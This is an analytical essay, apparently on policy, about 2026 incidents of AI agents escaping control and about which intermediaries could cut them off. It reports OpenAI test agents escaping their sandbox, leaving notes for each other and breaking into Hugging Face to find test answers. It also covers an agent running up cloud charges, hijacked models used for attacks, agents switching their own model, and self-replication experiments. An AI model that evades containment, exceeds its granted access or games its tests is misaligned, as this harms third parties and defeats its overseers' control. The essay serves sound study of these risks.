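A cloud provider's own tools detected ROME's cryptocurrency mining without anyone reading the lab's files, but mining produces recognisable traffic. If the agent had used the same chips to run another copy of a model, the firewall would probably have classed the traffic as ordinary work. The lab also had detailed records of the agent's actions at each moment, which most cloud customers would not have.

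The agent in the second case stayed within its owner's Amazon cloud account. In May 2026 the owner gave it full control of the account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent repeatedly rented the same set of five large servers. The owner found out a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The hobbyists banned the agent and decided to admit only real people.

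An identity check would have made no difference, because the owner had opened the account and authorised the agent to use it. A budget limit would have come too late, because Amazon's budget tool relies on billing figures that can lag by up to 24 hours, and the bill grew by an average of about $270 an hour. But Amazon records each new server within minutes, so if a launch alert had led the owner to act within ten minutes, the cost would have been around $45. The card company learned of the spending last, and refusing the charge would have left Amazon unpaid and the servers still running.

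The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards reduced, on systems it meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents got around these limits, left notes for one another on an internal server and broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They were mostly looking for answers to test questions they couldn't solve. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, which gave them a base for further attacks.

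An agent first reached the internet without authorisation on 26 May. Some OpenAI staff saw signs of this at the time, but the people who handled a server failure in early July did not know what the activity meant. They closed the routes they had found, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had missed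 or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI was the only company that could stop these agents everywhere, because the model behind them ran on its machines. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials and Modal could shut down one application, but the agents would have kept running and could have looked for another way in. OpenAI's cleanup in early July failed for the same reason, because it closed the agents' routes and then restarted the tests.

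Symantec, a security firm, found the agent in the last case by building a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Under these instructions, the agent was to use other people's AI models to plan break-ins, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The hijacked models' owners would pay for the computing, and the operators would have no account of their own for a model developer to ban.

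Symantec saw the plan but not its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy never ran the attackers' tools. Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers had no evidence that the agent had been used in real large-scale attacks.

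But other criminals were trying the same thing, and they had plenty of targets. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* (2026) reports that between March and May 2026, three operators tried to use decoys run by another security firm as the models for their hacking tools. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that two other firms found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. About half could take actions as well as produce text.

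### Has an agent moved its own model and kept running?

As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that any agent had copied its own model to outside machines and kept running there without a human operator. ROME and OpenAI's agents reached outside computers, but nothing in their developers' accounts suggests that the models moved. Symantec's agent had human operators and was designed to use models already on its victims' machines. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Sourbut says that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but he still calls a full escape hypothetical.

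The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against large escapes than against small ones, since a cloud provider could easily miss a single copy of a model on a rented server.

In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described how an agent might escape. An agent willing to break rules to reach its goal could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there, on hardware that its developer, such as OpenAI, would not control. The agent would either pay its own bill or run without the knowledge of the people paying, so there would be "no one to turn you off". It could then spread by hacking more machines or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

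Aguirre's claim that nobody could turn the agent off is too strong if the agent rents its machines, because the new host could still shut down the server even if the original developer couldn't. The claim is more plausible if the agent runs on a hijacked machine whose owner doesn't know anything is wrong.

Sceptics blame the incidents so far on careless developers and say we can learn little from them about AI systems escaping on their own. In the same Gulf News report, Vishal Misra of Columbia University calls OpenAI's test security "extremely lax" and says the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* makes a similar case about Anthropic, whose models reached the internet during tests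 because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. A security firm's analysis of four disclosed incidents, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* (2026), found that agents crossed a real boundary in only one. In two others they passed through misconfigured boundaries, and in the fourth there was no boundary.

The evidence supports the charge of negligence, because OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what had gone wrong. But the agents also found previously unknown security flaws and regained internet access after OpenAI tried to block it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals it had not intended, as much as a failure of security. Better precautions might have prevented this attack, but other developers will be careless too. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight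 ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes a different objection, that today's best models need enormous data centres just to run, so an escaped one would find very few places to go. That may be true of the largest closed models, but it is much less true of open-weight models, some of which fit on a single server with eight chips. An agent also might not need to take its original model with it. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that agents at Irregular, a testing lab, had changed their own underlying model. An agent could in principle take its instructions and notes to a weaker open-weight model and continue the same task.

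Thickstun said in September that he would worry more if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. On 12 October Anthropic published experiments on small models and cheap devices such as television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed individual steps of copying themselves but struggled with the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the sequence when Anthropic removed some of the security barriers. Anthropic predicted that small models could complete it on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

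The successful test used simulated devices that anyone could access, as Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) points out, and Anthropic did not show a model spreading between real household devices. Household devices would also be poorly suited to running a capable agent. In the tests, a model with nine billion parameters took 28 to 51 hours to get running. One with 26 billion parameters did not fit on a single television box, so it had to run across all fifteen, and setup took 71 to 150 hours. Anthropic estimated that a very large hijacked fleet might hold 133,000 copies of a small model, but that all the devices together would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, which is one H100 for every 3,300 copies. Renting 40 H100s would cost about $1 million a year at $3 an hour each. The fleet would be a nuisance and hard to remove, but it could not run even one copy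 of a leading model well.

### Three kinds of agent and who could cut them off

Which company can stop an agent depends on who supplies its model and its machines. An agent may call a model that a company hosts, run an open-weight model on rented machines, or run on machines that it or its operators have hijacked. OpenAI's agents are closest to the first kind, though OpenAI both developed and operated them. ROME, an open-source model, ran on Alibaba Cloud's machines, and Symantec's agent was designed to run on hijacked ones. The agent that ran up the $6,531 bill can't be fully classified because InfoQ does not name its model.

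The times in the table start when somebody identifies the agent and decides to act.

| Who could cut it off? | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Yes, within seconds, by refusing its requests | No, because anyone can keep a copy of the model | Only if the hijacked account uses a hosted model |
| Cloud provider | It can stop the agent's program in minutes, but the program can restart elsewhere | Yes, within minutes | Yes, if the machine is in a cloud, otherwise only its owner or network operator |
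| Chip seller | No | Only by refusing the host's next order, months later | No |
| Payment system | At the next payment, hours to weeks later | At the next payment, hours to weeks later | No, because the victim pays |

Developers of hosted models are in the strongest position to enforce rules, but they too have to notice the agent first. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used its model to extort at least 17 companies (Semafor, *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt*, 2025). It banned accounts and added a screening tool, but these measures helped only future victims. The model-switching that Irregular saw would weaken this control further.

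None of the four cases shows an agent renting a server to run an open-weight model. If an agent did, the host could stop the server faster than any payment firm could cut off the agent's money, and would only need to know which account it was using. But the agent could then rent another server elsewhere. In the $6,531 case, the owner was easy to find and had every reason to help.

Hijacked machines are the hardest to clear. Even campaigns that use ordinary malware, with no AI model planning the attack, are difficult to stop. Since April 2026 a criminal group has infected more than 3,400 servers, many of them running AI software, to mine cryptocurrency. The American telecom company Lumen blocked all traffic to and from the servers that controlled the malware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026). The criminals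 had already changed control servers 11 times. When Lumen published its findings, three of the 12 were still working and the campaign was infecting new victims.

That malware still depended on a few intermediaries, including a Russian service that many infected machines used for mining. An enforcer would naturally target that service, but an American threat may have little effect on it. An agent that copied itself from machine to machine and made its own plans might not depend on any such intermediary. Enforcers would then have to persuade thousands of owners to clean or disconnect their machines, and some owners would not know they had an affected machine.

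### An agent that cannot be punished

Liability works on people and companies because they want to keep their money and freedom. Fining or jailing an agent would be pointless, and it would be unwise to assume that a legal threat would change its behaviour. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent described the intrusion in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued. Cutting off a service works even if the agent can't be deterred. OpenAI ended its agents' activity by stopping their runs, whatever the agents were trying to do. This is a good reason to prefer chokepoints to making agents themselves legally liable.

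These cases are a much weaker reason to prefer chokepoints to holding the people behind an agent liable. In three of the four cases, those people were easy to identify: the lab that trained ROME, the owner of the Amazon account and OpenAI. Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that a company which builds an autonomous system, loosens its limits and fails to contain it is responsible for each of those choices. Liability could have given OpenAI a stronger reason to investigate in May. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, only stopping them could help, so liability and chokepoints work at different times.

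The criminals behind Symantec's agent are the exception, because nobody has publicly identified them. A chokepoint would be most valuable in such a case, since there is nobody identified to sue or arrest. But criminals who want to stay hidden are also the most likely to steal access.

### Stolen access and the identity check

An agent that uses a stolen account or an unprotected server never has to show who it is, because the owner has already passed any identity check. InfoQ describes a three-person company whose Amazon bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in AI charges in one day. Passport checks by Amazon would have identified only the three victims. OpenAI's agents likewise got into Hugging Face with 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online.

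Threatening the intermediary also achieves less when the agent's access is stolen. A bank profits from a sanctioned client, but the owner of a hijacked server loses money immediately and would gladly switch the agent off. Punishing the owner adds little except a reason to secure the server beforehand. But the owner doesn't know what is happening and often has to learn it from someone else, as the ROME team did from Alibaba Cloud's firewall. Identity checks still help a little, because the provider then knows whom to warn.

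Rules are easier to enforce against criminals who buy stolen access than against those who steal it themselves. Infobae reports that the security firm Pillar Security found an underground seller offering steeply discounted access to more than 30 AI providers for payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. PayPal could close that seller's account, much as acquiring banks dropped sellers of counterfeit software, but an agent that finds open servers itself would not need the seller.

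In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic about existing controls. They argue that agents should be managed as software, with the law on human agents as a guide to the harms to avoid. Most of what an agent does in commerce passes through an interface that another company controls. In one of their examples, an agent asked to book two weeks in Bora Bora can only send requests to the airline and the hotel, whose servers can require a valid login and a payment, refuse an order that breaks their rules, and keep a record. Desai and Riedl consider this arguably stronger than the way the law disciplines a human agent, who can act first and face the consequences later. They also rely on training models to behave as people want and on better explanations of what agents are doing.

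Their argument fits agents that buy things openly on behalf of a known customer, which probably describes most agents in use. It fits the four cases less well. Amazon's interface accepted every request from the agent that ran up the $6,531 bill, because the owner had given it full permission. Amazon lets customers limit the size of the servers an agent can rent, which would have prevented most of the damage, but this owner had not set a limit. An interface also accepts a stolen login until somebody cancels it. At Hugging Face, the agents also exploited software flaws to do things the interface was supposed to refuse.
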